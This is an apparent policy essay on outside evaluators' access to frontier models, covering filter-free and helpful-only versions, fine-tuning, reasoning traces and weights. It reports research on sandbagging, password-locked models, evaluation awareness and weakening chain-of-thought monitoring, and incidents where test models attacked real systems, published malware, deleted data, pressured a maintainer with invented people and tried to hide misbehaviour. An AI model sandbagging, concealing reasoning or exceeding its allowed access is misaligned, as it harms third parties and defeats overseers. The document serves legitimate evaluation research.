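A developer that sells access to its models already has an interface, a billing system and a way to limit each user's usage. It can admit an evaluator by creating an account with access to the unreleased model and raising the account's limits. Staff also have to answer the evaluator's questions and fix faults, when they are already busiest with the launch.

The computing is affordable too. If an evaluator runs ten tasks 500 times each, and each attempt uses 200,000 tokens, the total is a billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $10,000. A hundred times as much testing would cost $1 million, which is still a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

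Early exposure of the product is a more serious worry, since competitors could learn from a leak what is coming. Developers manage this risk with confidentiality agreements, and they accept similar risks for commercial reasons. Google first released Gemini 4 Argon without guardrails to a group of vetted cyber defenders, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. The defenders were early customers, not evaluators, but Google can evidently open a special interface to chosen outsiders when it wants to.

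The range of developers that grant this access also suggests that money isn't a major obstacle. Of the eight developers that the Future of Life Institute compared, five described some outside testing through an interface or of early versions. Z.ai, a much smaller company than Google, said it didn't limit how many requests evaluators could send. The institute's entries for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba read "Not Mentioned". That doesn't mean they refused access, and METR has piloted a risk assessment with Meta.

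Black-box access also adds little risk of exposure, because customers will soon be able to find most of what a tester can find. The tester mainly reveals problems sooner. An evaluator's report may still do more damage than scattered complaints from users, but both types of developer have reason to grant this access, as in the earlier worked example.

Refusal is more informative for the same reason. Nobody has measured how often committed and uncommitted developers grant black-box access, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose 95% of committed developers grant it when asked and 80% of uncommitted ones do. An observer who starts at even odds that a developer is committed should move only to 54% on learning that it agreed, but should drop to 20% on learning that it refused.

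It is hard to tell whether a developer has refused evaluators access. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) asked Google about the testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spokesperson replied that the model had gone through pre-release testing and that a report was coming, but did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. Google may have turned them down, or they may have tested the model under an agreement to keep that private. Google later described weeks of outside testing, which shows that it was willing to give evaluators access to the May preview, but not whether anyone outside the company tested the version released to the public in March.

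## Versions without safeguards, and the right to retrain the model

Google let outside testers query Gemini with its safety filters off, but the model behind the filters could still refuse to answer. A developer can go further by supplying a version of the model that does not refuse, or by letting evaluators retrain the model. Either way, the aim is to find out what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

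### Filters off, or refusals gone

A developer can switch off the filters for one account without changing the model. But the developer has to train another version to get a helpful-only model, because the tendency to refuse is encoded in the model's weights.

A test with the filters off shows what users could get from the model if they bypassed its filters but not its own refusals. A helpful-only model approximates a worse case, in which a user has also got past the refusals, perhaps by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, or a thief has stolen the weights and trained the refusals away. Evaluators need the filters off for this test too, or the filters will block answers that the model no longer refuses to give.

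How much a helpful-only model adds depends on the subject. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to make public. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version meant for release scored zero because it always refused. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and added practice in biology, the model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. On cybersecurity tests, however, the original model never refused and OpenAI's o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so a helpful-only version would have shown little more.

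### Who has received such versions

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Incident Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026 about a test that went wrong. The report explains that AISI, as a trusted partner, can disable developers' cybersecurity filters, and that it had done so for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic describes running models without these filters as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. It has also given British and American government testers prototypes of its safeguards before launch, so they could attack the filters as well as the model. Anthropic concluded that deeper access helped the testers find more sophisticated weaknesses.

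The evidence so far concerns filters, and there is much less public evidence of developers giving outsiders helpful-only models or fine-tuning rights. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* listed fine-tuning and models with reduced safeguards as part of the minimum access evaluators should receive. It also asked developers to give outsiders the same kinds of access their own testers get. Apollo says it has worked with all the frontier developers on tests before release, so the request suggests that this access was not yet routine.

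### How a few examples can bring out a withheld ability

A helpful-only model answers every question, but it may answer badly because it is sandbagging or because the evaluator hasn't found the right prompt. Fine-tuning can overcome both problems. The evaluator picks a task, obtains a correct worked answer and trains the model to reproduce it over many passes, then tests the model on other questions.

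Suppose one worked example raises the model's score on hundreds of unrelated questions. The example cannot have contained the knowledge needed for all of them, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the weights.

Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but this is a poor substitute for an evaluator's right to retrain the model. The service usually screens the customer's training examples and may check the finished model for unsafe behaviour. Correct answers to questions about dangerous pathogens would probably fail the screening. The service may also exclude the newest model. An unfiltered right to retrain lets the evaluator train an unreleased model on any data it chooses, including correct answers to test questions. If the developer sees those answers, it could use them to raise its scores more easily than with the questions alone, which is a new risk for the evaluator.

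Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, measured how well this kind of retraining works. To create models with a hidden ability of known size, they trained each model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password. They compared a developer that hides its model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' emissions.

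On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information to train on. Demonstrations from one area of a subject also tended to unlock other areas, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password.

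Poor demonstrations worked less well. Models that learned from a mediocre model's answers outperformed that model but often fell well short of their hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations like the one Anthropic ran on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

An evaluator who can recognise a good answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. In the experiments, this recovered most of the coding ability but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. Answers that match the model's ability become harder to write as models improve, and nobody can write them once the model does the task better than any expert.

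### Knowledge that comes back

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model altogether, a process researchers call unlearning. An evaluator who can only send prompts may be unable to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They then tried 11 attacks on these versions. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's internal values or weights. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, on which guessing scores about 25%. The table shows the original model and the best version from four of the methods.

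| Model | Score before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Quality of long answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

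Representation Rerouting would have looked impressive to anyone limited to prompts, because the best prompt attack raised the model's score by only two points. Tampering raised the score nearly to its original level. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood tampering, but the resulting model could hardly write a fluent answer.

Fine-tuning was especially effective, though it used at most 128 examples and 16 adjustments of the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single adjustment raised the score by more than 25 points. The researchers trained on biology papers, so some of the knowledge may have been new to the model, but it could learn little from one adjustment.

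These results also matter for models the public can only query. The better of two types of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. It did so on 60 versions against prompt attacks that AISI had kept secret from the rest of the team. Retraining can therefore give an evaluator a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might extract. The experiments covered only one small model and its descendants, so the figures may not carry over to frontier models.

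A later toolkit, *TamperBench* (2026), collects such attacks and measures both how harmful a model becomes after tampering and how useful it remains. Evaluators need both measurements because a model broken by fine-tuning will give few dangerous answers.

### An auditing game

Greenblatt's and Che's teams knew what they had hidden or removed, but a real evaluator does not know whether there is anything to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried to recreate that uncertainty in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not. It gave some of the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. Another team had to work out which models were holding back, and on which tests.

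Cedar, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had learned to imitate one with 8 billion, was the harder sandbagger to catch. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it counted five trombones as one, as the smaller model did, and nothing in its answers looked deliberate. When given its password, it got the total right.

The evaluating team first had 160 person-hours without the right to retrain the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used the models' activations to look for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, and Cedar was the only one it was confident about deploying.

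The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. After it trained Cedar on single correct answers, Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The right to retrain is much less useful to an evaluator with only a few days to use it. The team ran out of time to retrain Oak, the other sandbagger, on the hacking tasks where it underperformed, and the researchers later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by 35 points.

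Retraining also improved honest models, one of them by 10 points on difficult science questions, so a gain does not prove that a model was holding back. Even Oak's 35-point gain overstates what it was hiding, because its password unlocked only 13 points. Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommended that developers train models on the tasks being tested. This training is good enough for someone who needs to know whether a model could be dangerous, but it does not show whether the model was deceiving its testers.

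The team also trained the models to stop refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's scores improved and most test results got worse. Earlier studies had sometimes recovered hidden abilities this way, often with training examples closer to the test. The failure here means evaluators cannot count on a helpful-only model to show everything it can do, and may need to retrain it too.

The study is limited because the researchers trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform, and both came from the same original model. A model that sandbagged because of its own reasoning might reveal this in that reasoning, or it might resist retraining better. For example, it could fail so consistently that reinforcement learning would have no successes to reward.

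### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which OpenAI had planted errors for the model to find.

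The retrained model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the others. On four tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3. Training on 264 hacking challenges made little difference. The model had not been refusing such tasks, and many of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group judged the retrained model to be below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

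The test was much more demanding than an ordinary pre-release evaluation, but it still did not establish the model's maximum capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they had no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software.

Outside evaluators reviewed this experiment but did not get to run it. METR (2025) received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training tasks and transcripts from tests of another retrained model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, some of which changed the work substantively. For instance, METR had asked for training data closer to an important test of laboratory protocols, and OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors.

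OpenAI set narrow terms for the review. It considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It told METR it had fixed its thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but would not show them. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report, and it had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, although METR said its conclusions had not changed.

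A review like this has one advantage over letting outsiders retrain the model. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which an evaluator working through an interface would struggle to match. METR could check the reasoning and the transcripts, but it could not try attacks that OpenAI had not thought of or had not wanted to run. Anyone with enough computing power could try them once OpenAI published the weights, whereas the release of a closed model gives outsiders no such chance to correct the review.

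### A retrained model is a different model

Retraining changes the model that evaluators set out to measure. If a helpful-only model writes a workable attack plan, evaluators learn what the safeguards have to block, but they have to test the released version to learn how often those safeguards fail.

Failure is more reassuring in a helpful-only or retrained model than in an ordinary one, because refusal is no longer a likely explanation. But these changes can also make the model less capable. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's answers, for example, may disrupt its reasoning. A developer could also provide a badly trained helpful-only version, by accident or on purpose, which would lead the evaluator to underestimate the released model. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the two versions on difficult but harmless questions. Wallace and colleagues found that, with some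 care, they could remove gpt-oss's refusals while maintaining its scores on a general science test.

It is harder still to use an altered model to study how the released one tends to behave, because training a model to comply with every request may also change what it is inclined to do. Apollo Research argues that versions with fewer safeguards could reveal deceptive or power-seeking tendencies that safety training suppresses without removing. That may be so, but worrying behaviour in an altered model is only weak evidence that the released one shares it, though it is a reason to test the released one for it.

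### The incidents of summer 2026

A model without safeguards can do harm while it is being tested. In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's models had autonomously breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It later found a fourth, from January. All four happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built, and the models ran without cybersecurity filters. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

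In the most worrying case, by Anthropic's account, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

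AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately left the internet connection open to see what the models could do under the conditions a capable attacker would have. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real harm.

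Anthropic found that the missing filters would have blocked the three cases it had studied in depth, based on a test with a released model, Claude Fable 5. It also believed that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. So developers can keep giving evaluators models without filters, provided that someone pays for better containment.

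How often agents overstepped also depended on the model. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Those runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents used. In Anthropic's simulated version of a hacking task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models.

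Access changed within weeks. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for "several weeks", and Reuters reported on 31 August that it had resumed them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. AISI said it was building tighter network controls and monitoring that could stop an agent during a run. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate the company's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information.

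### What this access costs, and to whom

Every developer bears much of the cost of granting this access. Making a helpful-only version adds little to that cost if the developer already uses one in its own tests, as OpenAI did with o3. Fine-tuning needs an interface, engineers to maintain it and server space for each retrained version. Training on a handful of examples takes very little computing, but repeating OpenAI's worst-case test could take more than $1 million worth. A developer could therefore grant the right to retrain but make it nearly worthless by capping the computing budget.

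Security is the larger worry. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with this access learn how to get past a model's safeguards, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. After the summer of 2026, developers must also consider the risk from an honest evaluator whose test environment is badly set up. Isolated networks and live monitoring cost about the same for a developer that intends to keep its promises as for one that doesn't.

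How much these tests can hurt a developer depends largely on what it has claimed. If it has said openly that its model knows how to make a dangerous pathogen and that refusals and filters hold this back, a helpful-only test that finds the knowledge does it little damage. The same finding would badly embarrass a developer that claimed to have removed the knowledge, or that released the model with light safeguards because it judged the model harmless. A committed developer is more likely to have run a worst-case test before making such a claim. One that had checked its unlearning only with prompts could see its claim disproved after 16 steps of fine-tuning. Nobody has measured this difference, but if it is as large as the experiments suggest, an uncommitted developer should find it harder to grant fine-tuning rights than ordinary querying.

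The incidents do not fit this division neatly. The risk that a model will attack a real system depends partly on how its developer trained it, so careless developers should face more of it. But careful developers can be surprised too, and Anthropic said that its own audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. Judging developers only by the number of incidents would also favour those that had never allowed such tests or published the results.

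Every developer now has a respectable reason to refuse this kind of access, which makes a refusal harder to interpret. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A committed developer might well have hesitated to give another model to an institute whose containment had failed in July, but an uncommitted one could have given the same reason to avoid more bad publicity. Anthropic had announced by the end of August that outside cybersecurity testing had resumed, so its general pause does not obviously explain the decision. It would help to know whether another evaluator received Mythos 5.1 with its filters off before release.

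## Seeing the model's reasoning

An evaluator who tests a model without its safeguards learns more about what it can do, but little about why it fails or misbehaves. The reasoning trace may contain part of the explanation. A raw trace is the exact text the model wrote while working toward an answer, including false starts, abandoned plans and odd shorthand. In one trace that METR published, an OpenAI model wrote that some computer programs might be invalid because of "code illusions".

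When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary instead of the full reasoning. A summary tells a customer roughly how the model reached its answer, but it can omit the line an evaluator most wants to see, such as a remark that the task looks like a test. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models still return only summaries. Google displays the full reasoning in one of its web consoles but returns only a cryptographic signature through its API.

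OpenAI explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) why it hid the model's reasoning traces from users. One reason was competitive advantage. OpenAI also wanted to be able to monitor the traces itself, for example for signs that a model was manipulating a user. It thought this would work only if it did not train the model to keep its reasoning within company policy, and it did not want users to see reasoning that might break that policy. Hiding traces from the public can therefore serve safety, but this is no reason to hide them from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

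The commercial worry about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, is real. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. Companies that go to this trouble for imitated reasoning would presumably value the real traces more. OpenAI and Google described similar attempts to extract their models' abilities, according to Just Security.

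### What a trace adds to a test

When a model gives a useless answer to a question about growing a virus, its reasoning trace may show that it worked out the method but deliberately withheld it, that it got the biology wrong, or that it lacked a diagram the evaluator forgot to attach. Only the biology error is evidence that the model lacks the ability. Charnock and colleagues also expect traces to help distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from real limits on a model's ability.

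Broken tasks can distort a result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. In November 2025, METR reviewed failed runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by hand and identified seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Some tasks in the suite were ambiguous or assumed tools that the model did not have. A reasoning trace can make such faults easier to find, because the model may write down what it was looking for.

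Traces also help evaluators recognise false successes. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Cheating mattered far more by June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw traces. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted detected cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

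Finally, a model may write that it is being tested, which is called verbalised evaluation awareness and can change the meaning of a perfect score. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a test in which the model understood that high marks might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. It still answered almost every question correctly, so its scores gave no sign of sandbagging. But OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that 52% of the traces showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison runs. The model may have answered honestly because of that suspicion. Forkast reported that Apollo later found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

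### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company provided all the key background information METR requested and gave it reasoning traces in some tests. METR wanted to know whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, mislead researchers about its own abilities, sabotage their work, or survive and copy itself outside human control.

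METR used a program based on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to review 789 runs for sandbagging, and found no clear evidence. Its staff then read some of the traces and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly named METR and the task, "Fix Embedding". In others it guessed the wrong test or organisation.

Reasoning traces with nothing concerning in them are reassuring only if the model has not learned to keep concerning reasoning out of them. METR could not determine this by reading more traces, so it gave OpenAI a checklist of the assumptions behind its assessment and asked the company to confirm them.

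| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI confirmed | Why testing could not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not taught GPT-5 to hide relevant information | It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | A model that had learned concealment could also produce clean traces |
| GPT-5 was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the traces were harder to monitor than METR assumed | Only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model |
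| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them and no technique that drastically improved performance | OpenAI's own results and tools were private |

METR concluded that all the dangers it had examined were unlikely, and would probably remain so through another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR said the background information had made it much more confident than it had been in its earlier pre-release tests, though the system card doesn't suggest that METR would have reached the opposite conclusion without OpenAI's answers.

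A hypothetical example shows why the answers mattered. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and that reading its traces would reveal this 80% of the time if the model reasons openly. If the traces show no sign of sandbagging, the chance falls to about 2%. It falls only to about 6% if there is also a 50% chance that training has taught any sandbagger to hide its reasoning completely. A believable assurance that training did not do this would therefore lower the estimate from 6% to 2%. METR still had to trust OpenAI's answers, and a few months later, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said it had not independently verified similar statements.

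That later evaluation also shows how limited access to reasoning traces can be in practice. METR studied 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, and it had to use an interface without zero data retention, so OpenAI could keep a copy of the tests. METR read 30 of the transcripts by hand and ran a monitor over the other 51. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. At that rate, finding no sandbagging in 51 runs is still consistent with a model that openly plans to sandbag in about 7% of runs.

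The public saw less than METR did. Sato, who works at METR, listed what it had redacted from its GPT-5 report, including some longer extracts from the traces and details of the checklist. He said the redactions had not affected the report's conclusions or tone.

### Editing the reasoning

Apollo Research also tested GPT-5, with rate-limited access to its reasoning traces. The model took covert or deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, and in those runs its trace contained deceptive reasoning before the act. It was also less likely to write about being evaluated when it acted covertly. This suggests that GPT-5 behaved better when it suspected a test, but the correlation could have another explanation. For example, the scenarios most likely to elicit covert actions may also have looked the most realistic.

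In 2025, Apollo worked with OpenAI to test directly whether reasoning about being evaluated affects how often o3 takes covert actions. A model generates each token based on all the text before it, including its own reasoning, so changing that reasoning can change what the model does next. When the researchers removed reasoning about being evaluated, o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such reasoning, in a test with a separate baseline, lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

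An evaluator who had only queried the model in the first setting would have reported 13.2%. One who had also read the traces would have had reason to distrust that figure, but would not have known how far off it was. When the researchers edited o3's suspicions out of the traces, the rate nearly doubled. The higher rate is still only an estimate of what the model would do outside a test, because an edited trace isn't quite what the model would have written by itself. Editing also can't remove a suspicion that the model never writes down, and Anthropic has found signs of such unverbalised awareness inside its models.

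Apollo Research points out that standard black-box access doesn't allow this experiment. The developer has to let the evaluator replace part of the model's reasoning and have the model continue from there. The developer may reasonably be warier of this than of letting an evaluator read the reasoning, since someone who can write it could insert a decision to comply with a harmful request. Apollo did the work jointly with o3's developer, a closer relationship than most outside testers have.

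### When a clean trace misleads

A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. METR studied this in 2025 by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used one. Models can use simple clues without writing anything, so those are easier to leave out of the trace. This suggests that a dangerous plan is more likely to show in the trace if it requires more reasoning.

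Other evidence from that period was also encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read reasoning traces did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and that longer traces were easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that GPT-5 was poor at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, which suggests it would have struggled to disguise that reasoning.

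Concerns about monitoring models' written reasoning grew in 2026. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a model's need for written reasoning isn't enough to make monitoring reliable. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) collected warnings from developers. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use GPT-6 Astra's traces, and said the model could do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Google found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its traces remained legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

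Developers can also make traces less reliable by training against signs of misbehaviour in them. A model penalised for writing that it intends to cheat may learn to leave out the intention and go on cheating. So METR was partly reassured when GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly. It credited OpenAI with not training against the traces, and reasoned that if the company could see these faults, it would probably see worse ones too. METR added that it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection. It already had some grounds for this worry, since OpenAI had told it of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

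### The cost of sharing traces

The model produces its reasoning trace anyway, so sharing it takes a developer little computing or engineering. METR received an interface that showed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning one day after it first got access to the model.

The main risk is exposing a competitive secret, which both types of developer bear equally. That risk is much smaller when the reader is one evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Even DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three that Anthropic described, involved more than 150,000 exchanges. METR's 789 runs of GPT-5 were long, but they are not an obvious way to train a rival model. A developer can also limit the rate of access, as OpenAI did for Apollo. Davies and Bearman add that a trace may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out, which is a risk for every developer.

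The risk of exposure is harder to judge. Reasoning traces can damage a developer more than answers can, because they may include a model's acknowledgment that it was breaking the rules. A committed developer could have more to fear from this than an uncommitted one. If it leaves its model's reasoning alone, it may have to show evaluators damaging passages that an uncommitted developer has trained its model not to produce. Evaluators who looked only at the traces would then think worse of the committed developer.

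METR's checklist partly addresses this problem, because a developer that has trained its model to hide bad reasoning must admit it, decline to answer, or lie to an evaluator in writing. An uncommitted developer should find that more uncomfortable than handing over the traces. Nobody has tested whether the discomfort is enough to make such developers refuse, and the answers are limited evidence while outsiders can't check them or read them in full.

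### From a favour to a common practice

In 2024, when reasoning models were new, OpenAI kept o1's raw reasoning traces from users. By OpenAI's account, METR and Apollo have used traces in their evaluations of its models starting with GPT-5 in August 2025. That November, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that several outside organisations had received traces. OpenAI has also let the UK AI Security Institute read the reasoning of its misuse-monitoring models to help the institute find weaknesses in them.

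METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that the GPT-5 evaluation had inspired it to extend its risk assessments across the industry. It reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that by early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given it raw traces from their most capable internal models.

When a developer shares its models' reasoning traces with an evaluator that already has traces from four competitors, outsiders gain little new reason to think it committed. Some developers never gave up much by sharing them. OpenAI's 2025 study compared its own models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, and users could see the full reasoning of all three. Refusing to share traces now looks worse than it did in 2024, but only if people hear about the refusal, and METR let companies leave its exercise without public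 notice.

A developer can also keep granting this access while the traces become less useful. Models that do more of their reasoning internally may be faster and more capable, so a developer that keeps reasoning in readable text may fall behind rivals that do not. Davies and Bearman therefore want evaluators to receive details of a model's architecture along with its traces, so they can check whether the model still needs to write its reasoning down. Davies and Bearman also note that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the decline it had reported, and conclude that a developer's concern for its reputation may not be enough to keep traces readable.

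## Access to the model's internals and weights

Reasoning that a model doesn't write down still passes through its activations, which the developer can record. Outsiders seldom see these activations, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes black-box access as typical of third-party evaluations.

### From output probabilities to a copy of the weights

Before a model picks its next token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" 2% of the time and otherwise refuses. An evaluator who sends the request 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing only refusals. An evaluator who can see log-probabilities may need to send it only once, because the interface can return the log-probability of "Sure" with the reply (−3.9, the natural logarithm of 0.02).

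Checking the probability a model gives to an answer works best when a single token determines the answer. A model can word a long answer in many ways, so any exact wording has a tiny probability even if the model is almost sure to give the answer in some form. Probabilities can also mislead, because a model can be trained to imitate those of a weaker model. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the team that built the sandbagging models found it helpful to train them on a weaker model's probabilities as well as its answers.

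Activations contain far more information. A model processes each token in a series of steps called layers. One with 80 layers of 8,000 values each produces 640,000 values per token, and nobody can make sense of those by looking. A linear probe reduces the activations at one layer, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, to a single score:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

To build a probe for deception, researchers record the model's activations while it processes examples they have labelled honest or deceptive. A standard statistical procedure then chooses the probe's *w* values (which are separate from the model's own weights) and the constant *b* so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones low. A high score on new text means that the activations resemble those from the deceptive examples, but the resemblance may have nothing to do with deception. The probes in Taylor's game correctly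 flagged one sandbagging model across many tests. They also raised false alarms over harmless habits such as double negatives, and the evaluating team found it hard to know how far to trust them.

Gradients, which guide changes to the weights in training, can also show how changing each part of a prompt would make a chosen answer more likely. Evaluators can use them to search systematically for a prompt that defeats the safeguards. Gradients can also suggest which words in the prompt an answer depended on most.

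An evaluator who can change the activations while the model runs can test what causes a behaviour, usually with a steering vector. To make one, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as obvious tests and realistic requests, average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. At a chosen layer, they then replace the activations *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the difference and *α* sets the steering strength. If the model behaves worse when steered towards treating a test as real use, its good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test. But a steering vector can change more than researchers intend, and strong steering can make the model incoherent.

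Evaluators who run the weights on the developer's machines with their own code can do all of this, along with experiments the developer didn't anticipate when designing its interface. The developer can still watch them and end the session. With a copy of the weights, evaluators could keep their questions secret and repeat their tests years later, even if the developer had withdrawn the model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its questions secret. They add that some evaluators get direct access to weights for high-stakes tests, but that these evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer, such as being its employees.

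### Suspicions that a model doesn't write down

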